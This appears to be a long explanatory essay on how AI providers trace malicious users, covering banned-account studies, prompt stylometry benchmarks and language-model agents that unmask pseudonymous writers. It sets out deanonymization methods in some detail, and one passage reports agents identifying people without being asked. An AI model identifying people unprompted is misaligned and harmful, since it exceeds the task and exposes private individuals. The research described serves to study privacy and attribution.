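Azure's customer records alone would have been little help. Microsoft requires customers to give accurate names and contact details, but the group used stolen keys, so those details belonged to the victims.

Microsoft accuses the four named defendants of building the tools or supplying access to them, and at least two of them kept code in public repositories under their aliases. The people who had typed in the prompts remained anonymous. The complaint accuses four of them of using the tools to generate the harmful images, but identifies them only as "dazz", "jorge", "jawajawaable" and "1phlgm". It lists three more users only by the country where each appeared to live.

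### What 832 banned accounts can show

The largest published sample comes from Anthropic's study of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity. For each account, Guru and colleagues took a summary of what the user had done and matched the actions in it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of hackers' techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations in total. The most common activity was developing malware, which 560 of the account holders did, while only 54 used Claude to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

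The researchers also gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The share of users at medium risk or above rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think that attackers are using AI in more dangerous ways, but they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. If investigators get better at recognizing break-ins in progress, they will find more of them even if there are no more than before.

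The selection of accounts matters just as much, since the researchers took only those with enough detail to map onto the catalog. The median user in the study used 16 different techniques, and someone who asked for one phishing email and left would probably not have qualified. 80% of the users misused Claude Code, but this figure may reflect the selection as much as criminals' preferences, because a coding tool that runs commands leaves a much fuller record than a short chat.

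The study is useful for learning what detected attackers do with Claude, but it did not test how well Anthropic can identify them. It does not measure how many of the 832 the company could attribute to a group or how many it could name.

### Why published cases give no success rate

Calculating recall, the share of malicious operations that a provider finds, requires knowing how many it missed. Two companies could publish threat reports that look exactly alike, each with 20 convincing cases, even if one had missed five other operations and the other had missed 5,000.

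Precision, the share of identifications that are correct, is just as hard to work out from the reports. Companies write up investigations that succeeded, so their threat reports are unlikely to include bans they later reversed or leads that ended with an innocent user.

The companies also publish only some of their successes. Anthropic writes that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. This favors large operations by governments and organized criminals, which leave more evidence. Operators who publish their output, as Rybar did, are also easier to trace, because investigators can compare that output with the prompts. Our phishing operator sends his emails to private inboxes, so a provider has nothing to compare his prompts with unless a victim or an email company comes forward.

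Some individual cases have independent support. Meta removed the Facebook pages in the No Bell case, and X, without relying on OpenAI's assessment, suspended the accounts that had quoted the stranger's tweet. When Anthropic banned a user who was building a surveillance system for the company S2T, it found that the system closely resembled one in a leaked brochure, which the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. These checks are good reasons to think the published cases are mostly sound. But agreement between companies is weaker evidence when one has tipped off the other. Anthropic examined the Kenyan tweets itself, but it was looking for them because OpenAI had told it to.

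Outsiders can seldom go further, because they can see the posts but not the prompts. This matters most when the company has an interest in the result. OpenAI's June 2026 report covers one campaign against American data centers, which the company depends on, and another that spread false claims about OpenAI itself. Nothing suggests that its findings are wrong, and OpenAI admitted that hardly anyone had noticed either campaign. But a reader who suspected OpenAI of labeling ordinary critics as Chinese agents could not inspect the conversations to check.

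### Reasons for withholding the evidence

Microsoft has given the clearest reasons for withholding evidence. It did not identify the celebrities in the Storm-2139 images, to protect their privacy, and it left the images and prompts out of its court filings so that they would not spread further. It also withheld the identities of two people in Illinois and Florida because disclosing them might have interfered with criminal investigations. It dropped its civil claims against the person in Illinois for a similar reason but kept the right to bring them again.

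Other companies protect people in their reports too. OpenAI blacked out parts of the scammers' documents, some of which listed their victims, and blurred bystanders' comments in its screenshots. Guru and colleagues anonymized their data so readers could not identify the account holders.

Anthropic also sends some evidence only to companies that can act on it. In a case about fake dating apps, it published how the apps had evaded app-store review but gave the publishers' identities only to Apple and Google. For many cases, Anthropic does publish technical indicators, such as web domains and IP addresses. Researchers can use these to check whether a set of fake news sites shares a server, but not whether a particular Claude user wrote the articles.

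## Whether short prompts carry a stable personal style

Suppose our phishing operator returns after a ban with a new email address, a new card and a VPN. If the old and new accounts have only his writing in common, the provider can't link them unless his style is fairly consistent across prompts and differs from other people's. Tests on real chat logs show that prompts carry a personal signal, but a single prompt carries little of it, and some of what looks like style comes from the subject matter.

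### How stylometry works

A stylometry program starts by counting *features* of a text, such as sentence length, commas, misspellings, or how often each run of four characters appears. Runs of characters are popular because they pick up word endings, punctuation and typos without anyone having to list them in advance. The program then averages the features of everything a known author has written, which gives that author's profile. When an anonymous text arrives, the program counts the same features and gives the text a similarity score against each profile. A common choice is cosine similarity:

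$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Here *a* and *b* are the two lists of counts. The score is 1 if the counts are in the same proportions and 0 if the texts have no features in common. Differences in length don't affect the score, so the program can compare one prompt with a year of prompts.

Suppose a program counts only "pls", "kindly" and "asap". The operator's banned account used them 8, 0 and 6 times. A new account has used them 3, 0 and 4 times, which gives a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the banned account. Another new account has used them 1, 5 and 0 times and scores 0.16. With a threshold of 0.9, the program would link only the first new account to the banned one. Many people write "pls", so real systems use hundreds or thousands of features.

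A good feature varies a lot between people and little within one person's writing. The word "customs" is a bad one, because it appears in most of the operator's prompts but also in every freight company's prompts. Traditional stylometry therefore relied on function words such as "of" and "upon", which people use whatever the topic.

### From the Federalist Papers to 100,000 blogs

The best-known early success concerned the Federalist Papers, essays from the 1780s in support of the US Constitution. Historians disagreed over whether Alexander Hamilton or James Madison had written 12 of them. According to Time's *Madison's Avenue*, the mathematicians Mosteller and Wallace could not use sentence length to tell the two apart, since Hamilton averaged 34.55 words and Madison 34.59, so they counted 30 key words instead. Hamilton used "upon" three times per 1,000 words, 18 times as often as Madison.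 They combined the evidence from all the words using Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities, and concluded that Madison had written all 12.

Mosteller and Wallace had long essays and only two candidate authors. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues tried 100,000 candidates in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification* (2012). They took three posts from a blog and searched for the rest of that blog among all the others. Their program ranked the right blog first about 20% of the time and in the top 20 about 35% of the time.

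The researchers also let the program give no answer when its confidence was low. According to *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), an account of the same research, more than 80% of its guesses were then right, but it identified only half as many authors, about 10,000 of the 100,000. Without this option, accuracy rose to between 30% and 35% when the program had 40 to 50 known posts per author instead of the average 20.

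### Why prompts are harder

*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) compared the length of texts in several collections. The median blog post in Narayanan's data had 335 words. In WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, the median user typed 45 words in a whole conversation. At Hamilton's rate, "upon" would appear in about one such conversation in seven. Posts in a large Reddit collection are just as short, but that collection has about 300 posts per user, while WildChat has about seven conversations per user.

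Prompts are also instructions, which leave less room for personal expression than a blog post does. And much of a long prompt may be text the user didn't write, such as an error message or an article they want summarized.

Still, people do have habits in how they address a chatbot. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, studied the opening prompts of 7,955 WildChat users, using data that separates each request from the wording around it (such as "please" in "please write a Python program"). Regular users kept making new kinds of request, about two every three sessions, but settled on two to four ways of asking within about five sessions. People who had written "please" in one of their first five sessions used it in 29% of later sessions, compared with 2.5% for everyone else.

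A lasting habit isn't necessarily distinctive. About one regular user in six wrote "please" early on, so a provider looking for a phisher with that habit would still have many suspects. Zhu and colleagues also measured the distance between the wording of two prompts, on a scale where 0 means identical. Users' wording was closer to their own than to other people's, but not by a huge margin. The average distance between two users was about 0.156, while successive sessions by the same user were 0.08 to 0.11 apart.

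In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) found similar stability among about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, whom they recognized by logins and cookies. Users' sentences grew slightly longer over time, but the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times larger than this change. Hicke and Tomlinson measured broad traits such as sentence length and type of task, which can show that users are consistent but not that anyone could identify them from their prompts.

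### WildAuth: the same person on a different subject

*The Chatbot Knows It's You* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a user's style stays recognizable when the subject changes. Its benchmark, WildAuth, contains 1,755 dialogues from 442 WildChat users, and includes only users with at least two sessions and conversations of at least four turns. The system is given two dialogues and must judge whether the same person took part in both. None of the test users appear in the training data, so the system can't rely on having memorized them.

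WildAuth has three levels of difficulty. At the easy level, the system has to distinguish pairs of dialogues by the same user from random pairs by different users. At the medium level, the different users discuss the same topic, so a shared topic is no longer evidence that the same user wrote both dialogues. At the hard level, every same-user pair covers two different topics, such as finance and cooking.

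The system combines four kinds of signal:

- *Content* comes from LUAR, a neural network trained to place texts by the same author close together.
- *Style* covers traditional features such as word length, punctuation, function words and repeated misspellings.
- *Interaction* covers the time of day, the gaps between messages, how often the user changes the subject, and whether the user feeds the model's answers back to it.
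- *Personality* consists of scores for five traits, such as extraversion, which the system infers from the text.

The personality scores come from classifiers trained on essays, and the researchers don't claim that they are clinically accurate. A wrong score is still useful if it's wrong in the same way every time. Each of the four signals produces its own estimate, and the system gives the estimates less weight when they disagree.

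The table gives the AUC for the full system and for a traditional method that counts sequences of characters. The AUC is the chance that a true pair scores higher than a false one.

| Level | Full system, user's text | Full system, model's answers only | Character runs, user's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98.23% | 97.11% | 90.08% |
| Medium | 94.92% | 93.59% | 78.32% |
| Hard | 92.05% | 88.65% | 70.23% |

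The traditional method lost 20 points between the easy and hard levels, so much of its success at the easy level must have come from topics. The full system lost only six points. This is good evidence that something personal remains when the subject changes, although it may not all be writing style, because the system also uses the times when people were typing. LUAR, which uses only the text, reached 87.58% on its own at the hard level.

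A system with an AUC of 92% can still make many errors. The hard test had 467 true pairs and 1,257 false ones, and the system's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 76.15%. If precision and recall were equal, it would have found about 356 of the true pairs and wrongly linked about 111 pairs from different people.

The test was also small, with only 68 people in the hard test set. A few of them may have had a large influence on the result, because someone with four dialogues contributes six same-user pairs, while someone with 50 contributes 1,225. The full benchmark has 9,315 same-user pairs, but it would have only about 2,650 if each of its 442 users had four dialogues, so prolific users must account for most of the pairs.

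Wang and colleagues required at least four turns per conversation because they found almost no usable signal in shorter ones. Most WildChat conversations have a single turn, according to *WildFeedback* (2024), which used the same data. An operator who asks for one courier email per session and leaves would not have qualified for the test.

### How the model's answers give the user away

A system can recognize people from a language model's answers, without reading anything they wrote. Wang and colleagues attribute this to *mirroring*, the tendency of a model to adopt the user's style. A user who writes casually, for example, gets more casual answers. The answers also reflect what the user habitually asks for. One person in the data that Zhu and colleagues studied kept asking for "simple words only", whether the task was a story or a summary of an article about markets, and the answers were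 all noticeably short and simple.

At the hard level, LUAR scored 84.08% on the answers alone, while BERT, a language network that isn't specialized in authorship, scored 69.86%. This suggests that the form of the answers helped identify users more than their subject did. Mirroring may not fully explain this, because WildChat offered both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which write differently. If someone always chose GPT-4, the answers they received would resemble each other anyway, and the benchmark's filters don't rule this out.

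A provider that already has a user's prompts gains little from adding the model's answers. At the hard level, the system did slightly worse with both sides of the conversation (90.24%) than with the user's text alone. The answers matter more for privacy, because a company that deleted the prompts but kept the answers would not have made its users anonymous.

### Why technical and legal conversations look alike

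Wang and colleagues also sorted the hard pairs by how badly the system had judged them. The system did best on creative writing and role-play, where people can express themselves freely. It did worst on technical help and legal questions, whose conventions make different people write alike. For example, two strangers who paste the same kind of error message and ask for a fix will sound much the same. Emotional conversations were also difficult, because one person can sound very different on a good day and a bad one.

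These findings are more tentative than the main results because the researchers sorted as many pairs as the entire hard level contains, so most were apparently pairs that the system had trained on. But the explanation is plausible, and it would make malicious users harder for providers to identify. Someone who debugs malware or copies a payment page is mostly having technical conversations, and a courier email is supposed to sound like any other courier email.

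### PromptPrint: recognizing people from one prompt

Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) tested much shorter texts in *PromptPrint*. They took 20 English prompts from each of 1,034 WildChat users, 20,680 in total, using only the first message of each conversation so that the model's style could not have influenced the user's. The median prompt was 98 characters long, about the length of a sentence.

In each round of testing, the system trained on 16 prompts from each of about 828 of the users, then had to match single new prompts from the same people to their authors. The best version ranked the correct author first 64.2% of the time and in its top five 79.3% of the time. Random guessing would be right about once in 800 attempts.

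Most of this success came from a simple method that counts words and two-word phrases and gives more weight to the ones that few people use. This method alone was right 63.0% of the time, compared with 52.4% for a neural network that represents the meaning of a prompt. Patel and colleagues conclude that people can be identified mainly by their habitual word choice, and they found that paraphrasing a prompt removes much of this signal.

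But rare words are often topic words. If someone spends an evening asking about a novel, those prompts will be linked by the characters' names, which perhaps no one else in the data mentioned. Unlike WildAuth, the study did not separate a user's prompts by subject. Ten features that ignore content, such as punctuation and average word length, identified the right user only 24.9% of the time. That is still about 200 times better than guessing, so the prompts carry some style, but we don't know how much of the 64.2% it explains.

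### How one study can report both 64.2% and 2.3%

Patel and colleagues also ran a verification test, in which the system had to accept prompts from people it knew and reject prompts from about 206 strangers. They set the word-counting method's threshold at different levels of strictness:

| Strangers' prompts accepted | Known users' prompts accepted |
|---|---|
| 1% | 16.6% |
| 0.1% | 3.4% |
| 0.01% | 2.3% |

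These results look as if they came from a much worse system because the two tests have different requirements. To guess correctly in the first test, the system only has to score the right person higher than the other 827. In the second, it needs one score threshold that works for everybody.

Suppose a prompt from our operator scores 0.30 against his own profile and 0.20 against the next closest. The first test easily matches him to his own profile. Now suppose a stranger, whom the first test would never include, asks for "a Python function that sorts a list" and scores 0.45 against some programmer's profile. A threshold high enough to reject the stranger would also reject the operator.

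The second test is also strict about strangers, because it compares each of their prompts with all 828 profiles and counts a mistake if any profile matches. A 1% error rate per prompt therefore corresponds to roughly one error per 83,000 comparisons, if the errors are spread evenly. This is one reason these figures are not directly comparable with WildAuth's, where each false pair is a single comparison.

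The first test used a classifier trained to tell these particular users apart, while the second used plain cosine similarity to each user's average prompt, so a better verification method might narrow the gap. The 2.3% figure is also an estimate from the shape of the curve, because 20 prompts from each of 206 strangers gave at most about 4,120 prompts to reject in each round, and 0.01% of that is less than one prompt.

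The ten content-free features did so badly in this test that strangers usually scored higher than true matches (AUC 0.276). Patel and colleagues still say these features show that people are highly distinctive, based on a measure of the gap between the two groups' scores that ignores which group scored higher. A simpler explanation is that with ten rough features and 828 profiles, almost any stranger will closely resemble someone.

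A provider would usually have more than one prompt to work with. In the study, a larger stored history helped. With all 1,034 users, the word-counting method's first guess was right 38.7% of the time with five known prompts per person, 57.3% with ten and 62.3% with 20. The study did not test new accounts that also have dozens of prompts, which the system could judge together. That should improve the results, unless the new prompts are all about one subject and repeat the same misleading clues.

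### What WildChat can't show

WildAuth and PromptPrint both depend on WildChat, whose creators offered free access to ChatGPT in exchange for permission to publish the conversations. The collection has no user accounts, so researchers have to treat each hashed IP address, a scrambled version of the real one, as one person. *WildChat* (2024), the paper that introduced the collection, reports that some users' addresses changed in the middle of a conversation. Hicke and Tomlinson call this way of recognizing people "far less reliable" than Copilot's logins and cookies.

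Patel and colleagues argue that such errors only make their task harder, so the true accuracy must be higher. This is right for some errors. If one person appears under two addresses, for example, correctly recognizing them counts as a mistake. But errors can also inflate the measured accuracy. A class of students may share a school's address and paste in the same assignment, or a script may send thousands of nearly identical prompts from one machine. The system would then be scored as correct for recognizing the assignment or the script rather than a person.

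Repeated templates could be a serious problem. Hicke and Tomlinson found that they made up 39% of the conversations in a later and larger release of WildChat. They also removed 3,099 addresses that looked shared or unusually busy, which accounted for 677,000 conversations. Most of the templates appeared after September 2024, too late for the version that WildAuth and PromptPrint used. The main exception is a long set of instructions for writing Midjourney image prompts, which appears in about 145,000 conversations.

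Neither study lists removing templates among its filters. PromptPrint is more likely to have included them because it chose the addresses with the most prompts, which are the most likely to belong to scripts or whole offices. But half of its prompts were under 98 characters, so most of them can't have been long templates.

Systems might also use language as a shortcut on WildAuth. WildChat has users from many countries, and the two filters that Wang and colleagues describe don't restrict the benchmark to English, so a system could tell a Russian speaker from a Portuguese speaker without recognizing either person's style.

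### A newer test on programmers

Pham and colleagues corrected several of these problems. They identified WildChat users by IP address together with browser and language settings, and removed exact duplicates and prompts that seemed to come from bots. They also used SWE-Chat, a collection of conversations between programmers and coding tools such as Claude Code. Most SWE-Chat users have a GitHub account name, which identifies a user much more reliably than an IP address does. The researchers deleted account names, file paths, web addresses and project names from the prompts, and used only English conversations.

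The test simulates a provider whose customers all become anonymous on the same day. The system has author labels for the first three quarters of the conversations and tries to match the last quarter to those known users, although some of it comes from new users. A known user counts as identified if the system correctly matches at least one of their anonymous conversations. A new user counts as a false match if the system assigns at least one of their conversations to someone else.

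With the threshold set so that the system wrongly matched 10% of new users to known ones, it identified between 50% and 75% of the known programmers but at most about 10% of the known WildChat users. Random guessing identified under 5% of the programmers and under 1% of the WildChat users. The programmer result comes from only about 30 people, of whom the system identified between 15 and 23.

The 10% for WildChat is much less impressive than WildAuth's results, although the data come from the same project. Besides the stricter cleaning, the system had to search thousands of users instead of judging one pair at a time, and it wasn't limited to long conversations. Its results improved with longer conversations but got worse with older data, which is a problem for a provider trying to recognize someone it banned six months ago.

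The programmers may have been easier to find because they kept working on the same software. A conversation about an unusual database for bird sightings can be linked to last month's conversation about it, even if neither names the project. Rewriting everyone's prompts in the same formal style hardly reduced the number of people identified, which also suggests that identification depended heavily on content. It doesn't matter to a provider whether content or style links an operator's accounts, as long as he sticks to one scheme. If he moves from a parcel scheme to fake rental listings, the provider can link them only by his style.

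### The style of code

Programmers also have coding habits, such as how they name variables and lay out loops. Dipongkor, Yao and Moran (2025), in *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, trained seven language models to recognize 463 developers from about 12,000 pieces of code. The right author was always among the candidates.

The models had trouble with samples shorter than 200 tokens (the small chunks of text that models read), which is perhaps 20 lines of code. They also confused people who had solved the same problem in the same standard way. On solutions from LeetCode, a site with programming exercises, the models identified who wrote 94% of the C# samples but only 64% of the C++ samples. Dipongkor and colleagues think this is because C++ users write more similar code. But the C# samples came from four people and the C++ samples from 142, which may explain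 most of the difference.

Developing malware was the most common activity among the 832 accounts that Anthropic studied, but code from a coding tool may reflect the model's habits more than the user's, because the model writes much of it. A criminal who pastes in a program he wrote himself gives the AI provider a sample of his own style, but if he asks the model to write everything, the provider has only his instructions to analyze.

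## Whether what people write can lead to their names

To reveal a writer's name, the text has to lead to a record that includes it, such as a LinkedIn page, a scientific paper or a newspaper column. Matching two accounts to each other doesn't produce a name by itself.

What people write can lead to their names through the facts they reveal about themselves, such as their job, their town or the projects they work on, or through their writing style. For example, a woman might mention in separate conversations that she lives in a town of 50,000 people, works as a dentist and keeps bees. If one resident in 500 is a dentist and one in 100 keeps bees, and the two are unrelated, about one person fits. Someone can then look up the town's dentists and check which one sells honey. Identifying her by style requires none of these facts, but it does require writing under her real name for comparison,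 and a dentist may never have published anything. A style match is also harder to check, because it only shows that two texts resemble each other.

### From posts to a profile

People often reveal facts about themselves without stating them. A user who complains that the last ferry leaves at eleven and that the shops are shut for a saint's day reveals a lot about where he lives. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models inferred people's location, occupation and income from ordinary text with high accuracy.

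*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoProfiler, a system of four AI agents that together collect a pseudonymous user's posts and extract personal details from them. According to Lermen and colleagues, the system got 85% to 92% of the details right, but Du, Li and colleagues searched LinkedIn by hand to see whether the profiles led to real people.

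At that level of accuracy, a whole profile is less likely to be right than a single detail. If each detail has a 90% chance of being right, independently of the others, a profile of five details is entirely right only 59% of the time. A single wrong detail, such as the town, can lead a search to the wrong person.

### How Lermen and colleagues get from a profile to a match

Lermen and colleagues automated the next step too. Their method has four stages:

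1. *Extract.* A language model reads a person's posts and reduces them to a list of unusual and lasting details. The researchers' made-up example is a pediatric nurse in Nelson, British Columbia, who keeps ball pythons and brews mead.
2. *Search.* Another model turns each list into an *embedding*, a long series of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. A computer can quickly compare one embedding with tens of thousands of others and keep the closest 15 or 100.
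3. *Reason.* A stronger model reads the shortlisted profiles and picks the likeliest. It might notice, for example, that a candidate with the right town and the right snakes is 20 years too young.
4. *Calibrate.* The system estimates how good each match is and gives no answer below a threshold.

The researchers compared this with an older method, which two computer scientists used in 2008 to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. It works on lists of attributes and gives more weight to rare ones. In the version for professional profiles, the similarity of persons *a* and *b* is

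$$\text{sim}(a,b)=\frac{\sum_{f\in a\cap b} w_f}{\sum_{f\in a\cup b} w_f},\qquad w_f=\frac{1}{\log(1+c_f)}$$

where *f* is an attribute, such as knowing a certain programming language, and *c* is the number of users who have it. The top of the fraction adds up the weights of the attributes that both people have, and the bottom adds up those that either has. An attribute that nine users share counts four times as much as one that 9,999 users share.

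The table shows the recall of both methods in three tests.

| What the system had to match | Candidates | New method, 90% precision | New method, 99% precision | Older method, 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profiles to Hacker News accounts | 89,000 | 54.2% | 45.1% | 0.1% |
| Film discussions in different Reddit communities | 9,781 | 8.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| Reddit users' earlier and later comments | 10,000 | 67.3% | 38.4% | 0.2% |

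For the first test, the researchers found 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. They removed names, web addresses and other direct identifiers from the forum accounts and asked the system to restore the links. At 99% precision, it matched about 445 accounts correctly and four or five incorrectly. Most of this success came from the third stage, since searching by embeddings alone found only 4.4%. The older method found only 0.1%, partly because it reduced each person to 332 attributes, which could not record a detail like "once wrote the booking system for a ferry company". The 0.1% therefore does not show how often a patient human investigator would succeed.

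The task in this test is to find a named person's account. A provider would face this task if the police gave it a suspect's name and asked whether he was a customer. To find out who is behind a suspicious account, it would instead have to start from the account and look for the name.

The film test was much harder because the system could use only which films people had discussed and what they thought of them. Nearly half of the users had mentioned just one film in both places. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of the people with one film in common, 23.2% of those with five to nine, and 48.1% of those with ten or more. So even when the average match rate is low, a minority of users can be quite easy to find because they talk a lot.

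In the third test, the researchers split each user's comments into an earlier and a later half, with a year's gap between them and at least 100 comments in each. In the calibration stage, they had a model compare two proposed matches at a time and pick the more plausible one, then ranked all the matches by the results. This raised recall at 99% precision from 20.3% to 38.4%.

All three tests were closed-set, while a provider usually faces the open-set problem. Language models were probably also trained on much of Reddit and Hacker News. The researchers doubt that memorization explains the results, since the system did better when they let the models reason for longer.

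### An agent that searches the web

Lermen and colleagues also tested the task closest to identifying a stranger. They took 338 Hacker News users who had linked their LinkedIn profiles, summarized each person's posts, and removed details that directly identified them. They then gave each summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for almost all the rest. Its recall was 67% and its precision was 90%, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person.

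Two smaller tests on Reddit had weaker results. Among 25 academics, the agent named 13 correctly and five wrongly. Among 36 people who had asked for career advice in a forum for software engineers, it named nine correctly and one wrongly. After the researchers removed the direct identifiers, many of the career posts contained only general talk about software jobs that thousands of people could have written.

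Most of these people had linked their accounts to their own names, so recall would probably be lower for others. Even if the rate of wrong guesses stayed the same, as Lermen and colleagues expect, a smaller share of the agent's answers would then be correct. For example, if the agent named only 50 of 338 warier people correctly but still made 25 mistakes, its precision would fall from 90% to 67%.

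### Scientists who talked to an AI interviewer

The test closest to a provider's situation used real conversations with an AI. Anthropic had published 125 interviews its software conducted with scientists about how they use AI in their research, with some identifying details removed. The researcher Tianshi Li had earlier tried to identify 24 of the scientists by matching the projects they described to published papers, and succeeded with six.

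Lermen and colleagues ran their agent on the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, and it proposed names for 11 of them. The researchers checked the names by hand and judged nine to be correct, though they note that they can't fully verify these. In the other two cases, something in the transcript contradicted the profile of the person the agent named.

In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) also had AI agents trace people from redacted conversations with AI, by combining small clues with public evidence. In a separate experiment, agents sometimes identified people without being asked to.

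Nine out of 33 is a lot for transcripts that someone had already tried to anonymize. But scientists publish their work under their own names, so a biologist's description of an unusual experiment is almost a search query for her paper. People in most other jobs don't publish papers about their work, and neither do people who commit fraud.

### Kelsey Piper's unpublished drafts

Some of the evidence on style is anecdotal. In April 2026 Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished column into Anthropic's newly released Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who wrote it. Claude named her. She then tried other kinds of writing and other companies' models, and described the results in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*.

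| Unpublished text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political column | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| Report on a student's progress | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Piper | K.J. Parker | Not given |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | Not given |

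All the wrong answers are the names of other published writers. When a model doesn't recognize a text, it seems to name a well-known person who writes about similar things. This could be unpleasant for those people if anyone took the answers seriously.

Piper made sure that Claude wasn't reading her name from her account by using a private mode, having a friend repeat the test on his computer, and trying again through the API. Such checks matter, as one of her readers found. Claude kept naming Alexander and Yglesias when he tried it, and he realized that it was picking from a list of favorite writers in his settings. After he deleted the list, Claude repeatedly named Piper.

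In Piper's test, Claude couldn't identify friends who had published little under their own names, but it sometimes named other people in the same circle, including Piper herself. That fits the idea that people pick up their style from each other, but another reader suggested that Claude might have learned in training that Piper likes to run this kind of test and so named her too readily.

That can't be the full explanation, because Claude also identified other people from their writing. The Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle gave it an unpublished science fiction chapter, and it needed 1,132 words to name her, according to FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026). It needed fewer for her eulogy for her mother, even though she had removed some of the more specific biographical details.

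A more surprising case is Stevens, who describes himself in *Claude knows who you are* as a very minor internet personality. Claude repeatedly named him from a description of a jiu-jitsu move, a subject on which he had published almost nothing. His prompt also contained a paragraph he wrote about the experiment, which may have helped by showing that he runs tests on chatbots, but that paragraph alone was not enough for Claude to name him.

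According to *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a follow-up to Stevens's post, the next model, Opus 4.8, refused much more often and never named the author correctly. One commenter, however, reported that Opus 4.8 had recognized them from 500 words of an unpublished post, though it failed on another piece that Opus 4.7 got right with the same prompt. Some readers suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to withhold names, while others thought it had become worse at the task. Refusals matter less to a provider than to the public, since a provider could presumably run a version of its own model that doesn't refuse.

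### A systematic test on later models

Anecdotes like these can't establish how often a model can identify an author from their writing. *Truesight* proposes a benchmark that would test writing style separately from facts that reveal the author's identity. It would also test people whose writing a model may have seen in training separately from those whose writing it can't have seen.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) have since done much of this in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They collected 18,677 texts that had never been public or had appeared only recently, and asked five models who wrote each one. The models had no web access or list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, did best.

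Their largest set consisted of 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML, a machine learning conference, in 2020. One of the researchers had helped run the conference and knew who wrote them. Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. It can't have memorized the answers, because neither the reviews nor their authors' names were ever public, so it must have recognized the reviewers from what they had written or worked on elsewhere. It also named the author of 32% of recent short stories and novel excerpts and the username behind 31% of recent Reddit comments. (A username isn't a legal name, of course, and a provider would still have to find out who owned it.)

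These averages combine people who are very familiar to the model with people who are unknown to it. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the same Reddit community over the past year, but only 2% of comments by people who had posted nothing there. It correctly attributed every story by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book review site, but only 4% of stories by writers without a profile. The researchers also had the model rate its familiarity with each ICML reviewer from the name alone. It correctly attributed 76% of the reviews by people it rated most familiar and none by people it rated as unknown.

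It is unclear how much of this comes from style. Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers on language technology and asked an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, to name researchers who worked on each paper's subject. It named one of the paper's authors 12% of the time when given five keywords, and 53% when given the title and abstract. When asked who wrote the paper after reading the full text, it succeeded 76% of the time. The model is clearly using more than the topic, but a full paper also contains citations and technical details, so the difference isn't all style. Similarly, Fable 5.2 named the writer of 80% of the journal reviews that cited the reviewer's own work and 17% of the rest.

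The models' own explanations don't reliably show whether they identified a writer by content or style. Piper found many of Claude's reasons absurd. When Desai and colleagues checked the factual claims in four models' explanations, almost 96% of those they could assess were true. But a true fact about a reviewer may have had nothing to do with why the model chose that name. In one explanation, Fable 5.2 cited a reviewer's description of himself as a wellbeing researcher, his specialist view of a debate about income and happiness, and his British spelling with slightly foreign grammar. The first two are content and the third is style, and it is hard to tell which led the model to his name.

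### How often the models name the wrong person

Desai and colleagues told the models to give their best answer even when unsure, so most answers were wrong. On the recent public texts, Fable 5.2 was right 27% of the time. But its confidence ratings helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It gave a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of the texts, and 87% of those answers were correct. Someone who ignored the other answers would keep about four-fifths of the right names and get about three wrong names for every 100 texts.

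Models differ in how well their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with a stated confidence of at least 80% in 0.3% of its answers, compared with 3.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was right only about one time in 20, but its average stated confidence was 43%.

Desai and colleagues sorted the mistakes by confidence, not by whose name the model gave, so there is still no figure for how often models attribute a stranger's text to a famous writer. The few wrong answers Piper got suggest that it happens, but most of her texts were the sort a columnist would write, and a model might make different mistakes about a phishing email.

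### What a provider could do with this

A provider would have advantages over these researchers. Many people tell a chatbot things they would never post on a forum, and paste in contracts, medical letters and job applications. The provider can also read months of conversations together, while Desai and colleagues gave their models one text at a time. More text should help, since Fable 5.2 named the writer of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000.

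The account data may be an even bigger advantage. If the payment card carries a name, the provider only has to check whether the conversations fit that person. Even a long list of candidates helps. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the 3,672 names on ICML's public list of reviewers, it named the right reviewer for 76% of a sample of reviews, up from 55% without the list.

The name may also be in the provider's own records. Someone who runs a fraud from one account may plan holidays from another under their real name. The kind of match Pham and colleagues tested would then identify them even if they had never published anything.

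Otherwise, a misuser with no public writing can't be identified by style, however good the models become at it. Our phishing operator has probably never written a column or reviewed a paper. His prompts are also short, while Desai and colleagues used only Reddit comments of at least 200 words, several times more than a typical WildChat user typed in a whole conversation.

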